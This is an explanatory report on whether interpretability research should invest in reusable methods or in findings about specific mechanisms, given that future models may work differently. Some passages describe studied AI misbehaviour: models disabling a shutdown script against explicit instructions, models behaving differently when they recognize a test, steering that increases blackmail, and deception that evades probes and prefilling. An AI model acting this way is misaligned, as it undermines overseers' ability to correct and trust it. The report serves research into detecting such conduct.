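# Investing in interpretability methods or in interpretability findings when future models may work differently

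## Methods, findings and the possibility that new models work differently

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Developers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, and training then sets millions or billions of numerical weights. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for the internal computations that produce a given behaviour. They hope to use that knowledge to predict and control models, and to catch problems, such as deception, that a model's outputs would not reveal.

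Interpretability research produces findings and methods. A finding is a claim about how a particular model, or a class of models, represents or computes something. A method is a procedure that researchers can apply to different models to produce claims about their internals. Both can become outdated as developers release new models. A finding is durable if it is still true of later models, and a method is durable if it still produces true results on them after modest adaptation. Rerunning a method means applying it to a new model, including any retraining the method needs.

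The long-term value of interpretability methods and findings depends on how often models undergo reorganization, a change in the internal mechanisms behind a model's behaviour that is large enough to make earlier descriptions false. Nobody knows how often this happens. If it is rare, findings can accumulate as anatomical knowledge did. If it is common, researchers will have to study each new model from the beginning and will need methods that still work.

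### Inside a transformer

Nearly every current language model is a transformer. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each token it keeps a running vector, the residual stream. A transformer layer has two parts. Its attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's, and its multilayer perceptron (MLP) then works on each position separately. Both parts read from the stream and add their output to it:

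stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

After the last layer, the model turns the stream at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token that might come next. The final stream is the sum of the token's initial vector and everything the components have added to it, which helps interpretability because researchers can examine what each component contributed. The numbers the model computes as it processes an input are called its activations. They change with every input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends.

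In an attention head, the current position supplies a query, each available position supplies a key, and the head copies information mostly from the positions whose keys match the query.

Researchers once hoped to read networks neuron by neuron, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so much of the field now works with directions. A direction is a vector in activation space that tracks a concept or changes the model's behaviour when added or removed. A feature is a pattern of activation that corresponds to a recognizable concept, and many methods treat features as directions. In one well-known case, adding or removing a single direction makes a chat model refuse more or fewer requests. Barez and colleagues caution that such a result does not show that the direction is the model's only representation of refusal. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network, trained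 without labels, that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few active features out of many.

### The method: activation patching

The standard example of a detailed finding comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). They studied GPT-2 small, a language model released by OpenAI in 2019 that has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The task, called indirect object identification, is to continue a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in its favor.

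To learn which of the 144 heads do the work, a researcher can use activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, here the sentence above, and save the activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt that differs in one respect. If "Mary gave a drink to" replaces "John gave a drink to", the right answer becomes "John".
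3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the output of one head with the output saved from the clean run, and let everything after it recompute.

If the third run swings back towards "Mary", the overwritten head carried information that separates the two sentences. The usual measure is the logit difference, the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John", rescaled so that 0 means the patch changed nothing and 1 means it restored the clean behaviour in full:

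effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

The researcher then repeats the third run for every head and plots the scores.

In activation patching, pasting clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and pasting corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, show that each test can miss components that matter. If either of two heads can do a job alone, corrupting one has no visible effect because the other still does the job. If the job needs both heads, restoring only one does not bring the behaviour back.

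Patching a head also disturbs everything downstream of it, so a large effect could come from the head acting directly on the output or through other heads. Wang and colleagues therefore introduced path patching, a refinement that lets the change reach only a chosen target. They used it as their main tool, with ordinary activation patching in support. They worked backwards from the output, pasting in activations from sentences with three unrelated names. They first found three heads in the late layers that directly raise the score of the right name. Next they found four heads that shape those three heads' queries, and then they looked for what feeds those four.

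### The finding: a circuit in GPT-2 small

A circuit is a small subset of a model's components and connections that accounts for its behaviour on a given task. The circuit Wang and colleagues reported has 26 heads in seven classes, three of which carry out the main steps. Duplicate token heads detect that the name "John" has occurred twice. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) pass this on, steering later heads away from the repeated name. Name mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Of the other four classes, two help detect the repetition, one makes the right answer less likely, and one consists of backups.

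The team did not expect to find backup heads. When they disabled all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads then performed the same function.

Faithfulness is how much of the model's behaviour on a task a proposed circuit reproduces when the rest of the model is disabled. Here, disabling meant replacing the output of each head outside the circuit with its average over sentences that lack the relevant information, and the circuit retained 87% of the logit difference. That is a high score, but the circuit did badly on a harder test, which measured completeness. If the circuit is complete, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model should do similar damage. A deliberate search found sets of heads for which the two results differed by as much as 3.09, nearly the size of the original effect. The circuit therefore omits much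 of what the model can fall back on when heads are removed.

The description yielded a correct prediction. If the model relies on spotting the repeated name, then also repeating the other name should confuse it. Inserting "Mary had a good day" raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23%. The team conceded that someone could have found these sentences without knowing the circuit. All the results also come from sentences built from 15 templates, and Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching supports no claims about behaviour outside the prompts tested.

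Zhang and Nanda applied plain activation patching, one head at a time, to the same task in the same model. When they scored by logit difference, they detected one of the three name movers. They think recovering the whole circuit also takes path patching and extensive manual inspection. Finding the circuit depended partly on the researchers' judgement, so a procedure that runs without error on a new model may still find much less than it did when its inventors used it.

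### One finding at three levels

It is possible to state what Wang and colleagues found in three ways, and the statements do not stand or fall together.

The most concrete description identifies components, such as head 9.9 (head 9 in layer 9) of GPT-2 small, which copies the name it attends to into the output. The next gives the algorithm, which is to find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the remaining one. The most general states a principle that the circuit illustrates, for instance that attention heads can pass one another the location of a word instead of the word itself, or that networks have spare components that take over when others fail. In neuroscience, David Marr had already distinguished the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses and the physical parts that carry it out, and *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) urges interpretability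 researchers to adopt his scheme. Marr's top level, however, is the problem itself, not a general principle of the kind described here.

Findings at some levels are more durable than at others because each statement depends on a different similarity between the current model and the next. "Head 9.9" refers to a position in one model's weights. Another model may have a head in that position, but nothing in the training procedure gives it the same function. Architectural changes add to the difficulty. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) warns that results about individual heads may not transfer to models with grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values. Heads may not even be the right unit of analysis, because they often serve several functions, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. For example,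 two heads in the circuit are induction heads, a label that would mislead anyone who knew nothing else about them. Induction heads usually continue a repeated sequence, but the output of these two marks where the repeated name first occurred.

Neural networks can carry out the same abstract algorithm in different ways. One clear example comes from small networks trained on modular addition, which is addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. Earlier researchers disagreed about how these networks work. Some networks placed the two numbers on a circle and added their angles (the "clock"), while others averaged the two points (the "pizza"), so it seemed that networks trained on one task learn different algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that both are versions of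 one scheme, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem allows a number to be recovered from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. In the networks' looser version, groups of neurons each respond to a set of candidate answers, and the right answer is the one on which the sets agree. Although it is false that the pizza networks add angles, this description in terms of overlapping sets is true of both kinds, and McCracken and colleagues found that it held across network types, depths and training settings.

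These are toy networks with a single task, so the result shows what can happen but not how often it happens in large language models. An engineer who knows only that a new model probably solves a task by some version of a known scheme also still needs a method to find which activations to monitor or edit. In an intermediate case, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) report in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* that some directions found in one model can be translated into another.

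Something like the circuit's general pattern appeared in the next larger model, but the details differed. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads acting directly on the output, but not all of those heads attended to the two names. They still defended their narrow study, comparing it to research on model organisms in biology, where work on one species leads to discoveries that matter well beyond it.

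### Why reorganization is feared

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, described a dramatic version of the fear that future models will work differently. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he predicted a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's capabilities suddenly generalize far beyond its training, to fields such as physics and bioengineering. He thought its alignment, meaning its tendency to pursue what its developers intended, would fail to generalize with them. He compares this to human evolution, in which natural selection favoured whatever led to more descendants, but humans invented contraception once they could reason abstractly. He expects capabilities to generalize better than alignment because many different training situations teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, while nothing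 comparable pulls a system's goals towards the ones its developers wanted.

That claim is about goals, but Soares extended it to internal mechanisms in a follow-up post. He imagined scanning the brains of mammals throughout their evolution. The visual cortex gradually becomes readable, and the scans keep making sense up to the primates. Then one species invents language and abstract mathematics, and the old tools are of little use for understanding how it reasons about topology. He added that capability gains might not come from training, much as human knowledge accumulated in culture rather than in genes. If so, a description of a model's mechanisms could become outdated without anyone training a new model.

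If a new model worked differently, the circuit finding from GPT-2 small would still be true of GPT-2 small, but it could not be extended to the new model. This failure may go unnoticed, because an alarm that reads an old direction would keep producing numbers after the direction had stopped tracking anything of interest.

A stored method is more likely than a stored finding to remain useful, though it could still fail. Activation patching assumes very little about how a model solves a task, so it would still run on a new model given access to activations and pairs of prompts that differ in a known way. But a person must think of the contrast to test and interpret what the components do, and both become hard if the model's important concepts have no human description. Methods with trained parts would need retraining, and the new results might not mean what the old ones did. Soares was accordingly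 sceptical that interpretability would solve what he regards as the central problem, though he endorsed building the tools. He wrote that solving it would require tools that keep working on difficult concepts after the turn, an architecture that is easy to aim at a chosen concept, and an understanding deep enough to aim it.

People disagree about whether any such turn is coming, and they draw opposite conclusions from the evidence from evolution, which is a single case. Steven Byrnes, in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, reviews the argument and redefines the turn as the arrival of open-ended autonomous learning, in which a system generates ideas, selects the sound ones and builds on them without limit, changing its own concepts as it goes. He judged that publicly available models did not do this to any significant degree when he wrote, and expected that later ones would. Quintin Pope, one of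 the opponents he discusses, argues that humans pulled ahead because they could transmit ideas far faster than other animals. Language models already absorb human ideas at a high rate, so Pope expects no comparable jump.

A new architecture or training procedure could change the mechanisms behind ordinary behaviour even without a leap in capability. Such a leap might also leave many old mechanisms unchanged.

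### Who poses the choice

Few researchers explicitly ask whether to invest in methods or in findings. Trott (2025) comes closest in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, which considers the objection that there is less need for findings that generalize if automated tools can quickly discover the circuits of each new model. Trott partly agrees, but replies that an account of what makes two models alike would itself be a sign of progress, and that researchers would need such an account to make sense of results from many models.

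Barez and colleagues divide the field differently, into six orientations. These include a pragmatic one that judges work by its success on measurable safety tasks, an ambitious one that aims at complete understanding, and an automated one that uses machines to make discoveries. None of the six is a bet on methods or on findings. This report reconstructs those two bets from what people say about where effort should go, and most of those people support both to some degree. Sharkey and colleagues, whose review gathers the views of some thirty researchers, ask both for wider use of present methods and for better ones. Wang and colleagues' work on GPT-2 small was also mixed, since they developed path patching to find their circuit.

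## The case for methods that can be run again on each new model

The AI systems that worry safety researchers most do not exist yet. Researchers who study GPT-2 small, or a chat model now on sale, are using it as a stand-in for those systems, so the value of their work depends on what stays useful once that model is obsolete. People who favour investing in methods argue that methods stay useful because researchers can rerun them on a new model without assuming that it works like the last one. Two versions of this view appeared in December 2025, and they differ on which methods deserve the effort.

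### What a study of today's models is for

The mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which Neel Nanda leads, once aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda and seven colleagues, explains why the team stopped. Progress had been disappointing, and most existing techniques struggled with the behaviour that now matters, that of large models acting over many steps and writing long chains of reasoning. Models had also begun to do things worth investigating, such as recognizing when researchers were testing them. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, summed up Nanda's change of mind as a move from "low chance of incredibly big deal" to "high chance of medium big deal".

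A Google DeepMind team wants its work to help artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities or better, turn out well, and to be useful within about ten years. It distinguishes what a project teaches about methodology, meaning how best to solve some type of problem, from what it teaches about a particular phenomenon. The team thinks its contributions to safety are mostly about methodology, although interpretability might seem to be about phenomena. It argues that when a model is far from future systems, "most insights are not directly useful" and instead help to show which methods work. It makes an exception for insights that matter for safety in their own right.

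The team's example is a project on hallucination, the tendency of language models to make up facts. Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando, whom the team supervised, were studying the problem with sparse autoencoders when they found features they had not been looking for. Some seemed to be active only when the prompt named a person or thing the model had learned facts about, and others only when it named one the model had not. They guessed that the model represents internally whether it recognizes a name. To test this, they steered the model by adding a direction to its activations while it ran. Steering one way made the model invent answers where it would otherwise have said "I don't know", and steering the other way made it say "I don't know" to simple questions.

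That test is easier to pass than it sounds, because many vectors will change how often a model admits ignorance. The team found the result convincing because the search that found these features didn't depend on whether the model refused to answer. Even so, the team thinks the project mattered more as evidence that sparse autoencoders can uncover things nobody thought to look for than for what it revealed about hallucination. A later model may handle unfamiliar names differently, but a researcher who knows that sparse autoencoders are good for exploration will still know to try them on it.

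Even on this argument, the case for a method depends partly on findings. The project counts in favour of sparse autoencoders only if the features really do track recognition, which someone had to check. "Sparse autoencoders are good for exploration" is also a generalization about models, and a new kind of model could make it false. The team's bet is safer only because this generalization assumes less. It requires later models to represent concepts in roughly the form that sparse autoencoders look for, but not to sort names into known and unknown.

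### Proxy tasks

Researchers cannot try out a method on a model that does not exist yet, so the team pairs a "North Star" with a proxy task. The North Star is an intermediate goal towards making AGI go well, such as stopping future models from behaving differently when they recognize a test. The proxy task is a measurable task on a current model that stands in for the North Star. In this example, the task is to find a current model that behaves differently under test and try to suppress the difference, as Anthropic did in its audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The team considers a proxy task suitable only if success at it would convince a researcher of real progress towards the North Star.

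The team came to this view through its own work on sparse autoencoders. In 2024 it spent months improving them on a score that weighed how accurately they reproduced a model's activations against how few features they used. The score rose, but nobody could say what a given value meant in practice. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) doubted that he had learned much in the first half of 2024. The team learned more when it asked what people could do with the technique. Sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting hypotheses, but they did worse than simpler tools when the researcher already knew which concept to look for.

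A proxy task can be a simple prediction, such as what deleting the refusal direction will do to a chat model. It can also be a game, such as one in which researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and challenged colleagues who did not know the goal to find it. Google DeepMind wants proxy tasks to refer to something outside interpretability. For example, a report that a feature seems to represent evaluation awareness is weaker evidence than a report that steering with a vector built from test-related prompts makes the model blackmail people more often.

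The team still allows exploratory projects, but with a time limit, ideally two weeks. After that, the researcher looks for a proxy task that the new insight helps to solve, and usually moves on if there is none. The team also advises exploring in settings that resemble future systems in some important respect. It lists GPT-2 small as a setting that does not, because researchers can too easily end up studying quirks that will not generalize. By that standard, mapping a circuit in GPT-2 small, as Wang and colleagues did, would need an unusually good justification.

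### Method minimalism

The team chooses tools by "method minimalism", which means starting with the simplest methods that take the least work and trying complicated ones only after those have failed. The simple methods include rewording the prompt, reading the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers), steering, and training a probe, which is a small classifier that reads a concept from activations. The team follows this rule partly to counter a bias they had noticed in themselves towards intellectually satisfying techniques.

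The team illustrates the rule with a case in which models resisted shutdown. A model works through math problems in a computer terminal and learns that it will be shut down if it asks for the next problem. It has access to the shutdown script, and models sometimes disabled the script even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. After reading the chain of thought of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of Google's models, the team hypothesized that the model resisted out of confusion rather than self-preservation, because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown and did not know which instruction took priority. They then added a line to the prompt saying that shutdown took absolute precedence. Gemini complied every time, so they ended the investigation without examining any activations.

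Palisade, a group that studies such behaviour, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clarified prompt. Confusion about priorities was therefore a good explanation of Gemini's resistance but an incomplete one of Codex's. The procedure for checking that explanation worked on both and gave different results. This is the pattern that people who favour methods expect, although the models came from two developers and were not successive generations from one. Rerunning a method may still reveal little. The DeepMind team could only speculate about why Codex behaved as it did, because OpenAI keeps those models closed.

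Simple methods don't always last, either. Reading a chain of thought works only while models reason in legible text. In a companion piece, Google DeepMind considers it likely that the field will eventually move to models that reason in vectors, which carry more information than words, and expects this to break chain-of-thought monitoring. With method minimalism, the team picks the best tool for the current model, but that tool may not work on the next one. The team would then have to start again from the simplest tool that still worked.

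### Training an AI system to do the interpreting

Jacob Steinhardt, a co-founder of the research lab Transluce, wrote *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) partly in reply to Nanda's team. He agrees with the pragmatists that research needs to answer to measurable behaviour, but thinks they underrate how much of a network's computation is compositional, with complex operations built out of simpler ones. The ambitious alternative, in which people work out the whole network from the bottom up, struck him as very indirect and perhaps impossible. He would train an AI system to acquire that understanding in people's place, in three steps:

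1. Choose a task that an assistant could do well only by learning something important about another model's internals. It might predict the result of an intervention, or pick out the neurons whose removal switches a given behaviour off.
2. Train the assistant on that task with a large amount of data.
3. Make what it has learned available to people, either by forcing the information through a channel that they can read or by rewarding the assistant for explaining itself.

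The lab's example is the predictive concept decoder, which answers questions about a model using only a short list of concepts drawn from its activations. Steinhardt says he values such short lists because people can inspect them, and that he would happily replace them with something richer, such as logical formulas.

He calls the approach "scalable by design" because a developer can improve the assistant by adding compute and data. He appeals to the "bitter lesson" of AI research, that systems which learn from more data and compute tend to overtake systems built around people's own insights. Much of the training data is also easy to produce. The model under study produces activations and outputs whenever it processes text, and each pair is a training example for the assistant. A lab can generate new pairs for each new model.

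In theory, reorganization threatens this variant less than any other. Activation patching needs a person to choose the contrast, whereas a trained assistant would learn unfamiliar mechanisms the same way as familiar ones, as long as they helped it with its task. Steinhardt says that the assistant has an incentive to understand its subject completely and "presumably" would do so given enough data and a large enough model. But training rewards the assistant for predicting what the subject model does on the training data, so a behaviour that appears once in a million cases hardly affects its score, even though it may be the one that matters most for safety.

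### Scans and repairs

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped for something like a brain scan that developers could run on every model. It would have a high probability of revealing a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power and weaknesses that would let users get around a model's safeguards. Developers would scan a model, train it further to fix the problems, and scan it again, as doctors use MRI to follow a disease.

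Amodei also reported figures that suggest collecting findings by hand would be impractical. Anthropic had identified more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and believed that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. Its researchers had traced a small number of circuits manually, and Amodei expected a model to contain millions. He strongly expected interpretability to become a reliable diagnostic tool within five to ten years, and said that Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. But he thought that systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and feared that interpretability would not be ready in time.

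His MRI analogy favours methods less than it first appears to, because reading a scan depends on durable findings. Radiologists already know what a healthy brain and a tumour look like, and that knowledge holds from one patient to the next. If every patient had a different anatomy, the scanner would still produce images, but few people could read them.

*Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, a research agenda by Barez published at Oxford in January 2026, extends the idea from finding faults in a model to fixing them. Barez imagines a family doctor who doubts an AI system's diagnosis and asks for its reasons. The system reports that the model linked the patient's fatigue to iron deficiency, which is common at that age. The doctor knows that the usual assumption fails for this patient's group, and says so. An AI agent then turns the objection into a hypothesis about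 the model's internals, locates the components responsible, compares several ways of editing them, applies the one with the fewest side effects and checks the result. Eight research questions cover the sequence from the expert's query to the verified correction. Barez presents this as a proposal, not a finished system.

Barez agrees with Steinhardt that interpretability must scale, and thinks trained assistants could be part of his own system. But he disagrees about what makes an explanation good. Concept decoders and similar tools are trained to predict, and he worries that a system trained that way could produce explanations that sound right but don't help an expert catch a mistake. He would judge an explanation by whether the expert spots the error and whether the repair then works. He expects the system to improve as corrections accumulate.

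Barez calls those corrections permanent, in contrast to an instruction in a prompt, which lasts for one conversation. But they are edits to one model's weights, and a successor trained from scratch does not inherit them. If the developer has kept a record of what the doctor said, the agent can reuse the doctor's knowledge about patients to look for the same mistake in the successor and repair it, though it has to find where the error sits in the new model.

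### Where the variants conflict

Sparse autoencoders seem well suited to being rerun on new models, because they do not require a researcher to decide beforehand which concept to look for and labs have scaled them to very large models. But Nanda's team cut back its research on them in 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, writing for the team, reported that probes built on sparse autoencoders did worse than ordinary linear probes at recognizing harmful requests of kinds absent from the training data. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) matched several of the technique's apparent successes with simple baselines, though Nanda and Rajamanoharan were coauthors, so this was not a fully independent check. Smith and colleagues still saw a use for the technique in exploration and debugging, but suggested that the field had invested too much in it.

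Steinhardt could accept all of this, blame the training objective, and still argue for building a scalable method with a better one. A sparse autoencoder learns to reproduce activations, which nobody wants for its own sake, so the value of improving it with more compute is unclear. More compute should be more useful for an end-to-end assistant, because it learns to predict behaviour or the effects of interventions, and people want those predictions.

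The Google DeepMind team would first want evidence that such a method works better than simple ones. It says it would welcome a highly complex technique that verifiably beat them on an important proxy task. Its companion piece favours automation more than the slogan of minimalism suggests. In that piece, the team recommends work on agents that use interpretability tools and on models trained to describe activations in words, which is close to what Steinhardt proposes. It argues that researchers should learn to automate now, in case AI research speeds up sharply. The team's mid-2026 posts, listed in *GDM Interp Progress Updates*, include one on building agents that compare two models.

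Nanda's team and Steinhardt still disagree about what counts as evidence for a method. Nanda's team looks at how well it performs today on the most realistic task available, compared with well-built simple alternatives. Steinhardt gives weight to how a method will improve as resources grow, which could justify investing in one that still performs worse than a probe. Past experience in machine learning partly supports him, but sparse autoencoders also looked promising as they grew, and Nanda's team regrets spending so long on them without a test.

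The DeepMind team and Steinhardt would also leave researchers different things to use on the next model. The team relies heavily on what it calls the skills, tools and tastes of interpretability researchers, including the judgement to pick a good problem and to distrust a pleasing result. These can remain useful after almost any change in how models work, but they are scarce and slow to acquire. Steinhardt would leave a training recipe. It is easy to copy, but it could fail without anyone noticing if the people who run it have stopped looking inside models themselves.

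### Whether proxy tasks mislead

A method that does well on a proxy task may just be fitted to that task's peculiarities. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. The team raises this objection to its own work, giving the example of a lie detector that catches only models that spell out their intention to lie. Such a detector would score well on a benchmark full of these confessions but miss a model that deceived strategically. The hidden-goal game had this kind of flaw. Players received a dataset that contained some of the suspicious documents used to implant the goal, so some winning approaches amounted to a sophisticated text search.

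The team replies that researchers should regularly challenge their own results by asking how the proxy could diverge from the North Star, and should change the task when it does. When every available proxy is poor, Google DeepMind usually advises waiting until there are better models to study. It thinks detecting deception in models that reason in vectors is one such case. This advice is sensible for known weaknesses but helps less with reorganization, because researchers cannot compare the proxy with a future model.

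A commenter on the team's post argued this point using prefilling, in which the researcher writes the opening words of the model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and lets the model continue. The team had praised prefilling for drawing out secrets. The commenter expected it to fail as models grew more capable and learned to watch for it, and suggested testing this now by training a model to know about the trick. Prefilling would rank highly in tests on ordinary current models but might rank near the bottom in tests on the modified one. The reply accepted that a model built to test one narrow, expected change can be informative, but preferred realistic behaviour in real models where available. Training the expected change into a model seems the better way to learn whether a method will last, though it covers only changes that someone has thought of.

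### Whether the approach crowds out deep science

Richard Ngo, a researcher who works on the theory of agency, objected in the same discussion to this whole style of reasoning. He thinks that asking how a project will make a difference, whether it suits one's comparative advantage and whether it will be useful in ten years leads people away from important scientific contributions, which often come from open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how mechanics or evolution would change the world, especially before they had the theories. Ngo later clarified that he wants more research that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and let people know in advance that a solution works. In his view, this was the goal of ambitious interpretability, while pragmatic interpretability is aimed at engineering and could end up producing evidence to persuade politicians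 and the heads of AI labs.

David Bau, an interpretability researcher, defended curiosity at a workshop that month. In *In Defense of Curiosity*, Bau (2025) answered Nanda with the history of Venetian glassmaking, whose transformation in the seventeenth century reminded him of the present state of interpretability. A later post, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, objects to using interpretability's tools while measuring success by a chosen downstream metric.

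The Google DeepMind team concedes that basic science may well produce the largest breakthroughs, that some fraction of the field should pursue it, and that the team's own members disagree about how much of it to do. Its argument is only about what the next researcher should work on. Most people in the field already prefer curiosity-driven work because they enjoy it, so the team expects the field to have too much of it relative to its value. The team adds that knowing which ideas are great is harder than persevering with them, and that regular tests help identify them. Rohin Shah, a colleague of Nanda's, replied to Ngo that most progress in the world comes from incremental work, and that much of what Ngo was calling engineering is what other people call science.

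Newton and Darwin are weak evidence for Ngo's case, because we remember the curious people who succeeded. His case is stronger on where methods come from. Wang and colleagues developed path patching to explain one behaviour of one small model, and the DeepMind team took up sparse autoencoders hoping to decompose any activation into interpretable parts. The team acknowledges that ambitious work has produced useful tools. It wants new methods too, but prefers to start from a task on which the standard ones have failed. If the whole field followed this advice, it would become very good at choosing among its existing tools but might develop fewer new ones.

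## The case for findings about specific mechanisms

People who favour findings think they can safely assume quite a lot about the next model, whereas people who favour rerunning methods want to assume as little as possible. If separately trained networks tend to arrive at the same mechanisms, a careful description of one network also partly describes the others.

### The universality hypothesis

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) presents three claims about neural networks as speculative: features are the basic units of a network, weights connect features into circuits that people can study and understand, and analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. Others had already suggested versions of the third claim, the universality hypothesis.

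The main example is the curve detector, a neuron that responds to a curved edge at a particular angle. Curve detectors come in families that together cover every angle. In InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, researchers traced how one layer builds them from cruder detectors in an earlier layer. The weights from a crude detector to a curve detector of similar orientation are positive along the path of a curve, so the curve detector responds when short pieces of edge line up along that path. Crude detectors for opposing orientations suppress it. To check this account, the researchers set the weights by hand to match it, and the handmade detectors behaved much like the trained ones.

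The team found curve detectors in every non-trivial vision model it examined carefully, including several with different architectures. It also found high-low frequency detectors in several of them. These neurons respond to fine detail on one side of an image patch and a smooth area on the other, which often marks the edge of an object against a blurred background. The high-low frequency detectors are more persuasive evidence because the team had not anticipated them, whereas many people would have expected curve detectors.

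The hypothesis predicts that different networks learn the same features and build them in the same way. A correlation between neurons isn't enough to show this, because one network's fur detector and another's dog detector will often respond to the same pictures. Olah and colleagues therefore described a stricter test, in which researchers would characterize features over several layers of several networks, show that the features are the same, and then show that the same pattern of weights connects them. The hypothesis would fail if equally capable networks used unrelated features for the same task, or built the same features in unrelated ways.

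In 2020 the team had not run this test. They called their evidence anecdotal and said that low-level visual features might be the exception. This reservation is serious because edges and curves are everywhere in photographs, so detecting them is useful for any network trained on photographs. It is much less obvious that networks would converge on one way to represent a plan or a lie.

Olah and colleagues wrote that if universality holds in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and recognize its entries in each new network. If it is mostly false, researchers would have to focus on a few models of particular importance to society "and hope they stop changing every year". The team compared this to a world in which every animal species had unrelated anatomy, where few people would study anything but humans and some domestic animals. They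 also allowed for the possibility that only some lessons carry over.

### Knowledge that reaches beyond current models

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao defended trying to understand neural networks fully, in the same month that Nanda's team explained why it had given up on that goal. Gao works on interpretability at OpenAI but wrote in a personal capacity. He thinks AGI will probably look very different from current models, so researchers should want knowledge that applies beyond them.

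He argues that people who understand why a safety technique works can tell which changes to a model might break it, so the technique is more likely to keep working, or they at least get some warning before it fails. He compares people who know only that a technique works, and so cannot tell when it will stop, to someone who repairs software by toggling settings until the fault goes away. He adds that many pragmatic approaches will certainly break at some point, and that their supporters hope they last long enough.

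Understanding also helps when a model's behaviour has several possible explanations. For example, a model that shares its developers' aims can act the same as one that only pretends to. Gao compares this to debugging, where print statements give a programmer a few confusing clues at a time, but a debugger suddenly reveals how many of their assumptions were wrong.

Gao's premise weakens his conclusion, because the more AGI differs from current models, the less likely it is to contain the mechanisms that researchers describe today. Universality would make those mechanisms more likely to carry over, but only by making AGI less different internally than he expects. His argument is therefore strongest for general findings about how networks store and combine information, and weakest for lists of components. Understanding a mechanism also gives a warning only if someone checks for that mechanism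 in the next model. A team that knows which mechanism its deception monitor relies on can do this, but it needs a working method.

Pragmatists worry that ambitious research has no good measure of success. Gao replies that it has several. Researchers can write an explanation of when a feature is active, replace the feature's real activations with ones simulated from the explanation, and see how much the model's performance drops. They can also test a circuit by causal scrubbing, which swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the proposed explanation implies that the swap should make no difference. He concedes that every existing technique scores zero on the strongest metrics devised so far, so researchers have to use weaker ones. He takes this as proof that there is plenty of progress left to measure, though it also shows that full understanding is far away.

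### Circuits in weight-sparse transformers

Gao's main evidence of progress is *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), on which he was the lead author. The team trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. After each training update, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights available and gradually tightened the limit, until only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream (a channel is one number in the residual stream vector), which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many channels.

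The team wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations of a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still did it well, freezing everything outside the circuit at its average activation over the training data. At any given level of performance, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted text equally well. Deleting only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

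The simplest example is a circuit that closes a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Two neurons in the first layer respond to the opening mark. One detects quotation marks, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value, so it finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

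Gao contrasts circuits like this with the one that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, which has over two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each and leaves out the MLPs. He says his team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison somewhat favours the new work, as Gao acknowledges, because his team trained models to be easy to explain, whereas Wang and colleagues had to explain an existing model. He guesses that his team could extend the technique to existing models. The team also chose the three circuits it interpreted by hand for their apparent simplicity, and spent about a day on each.

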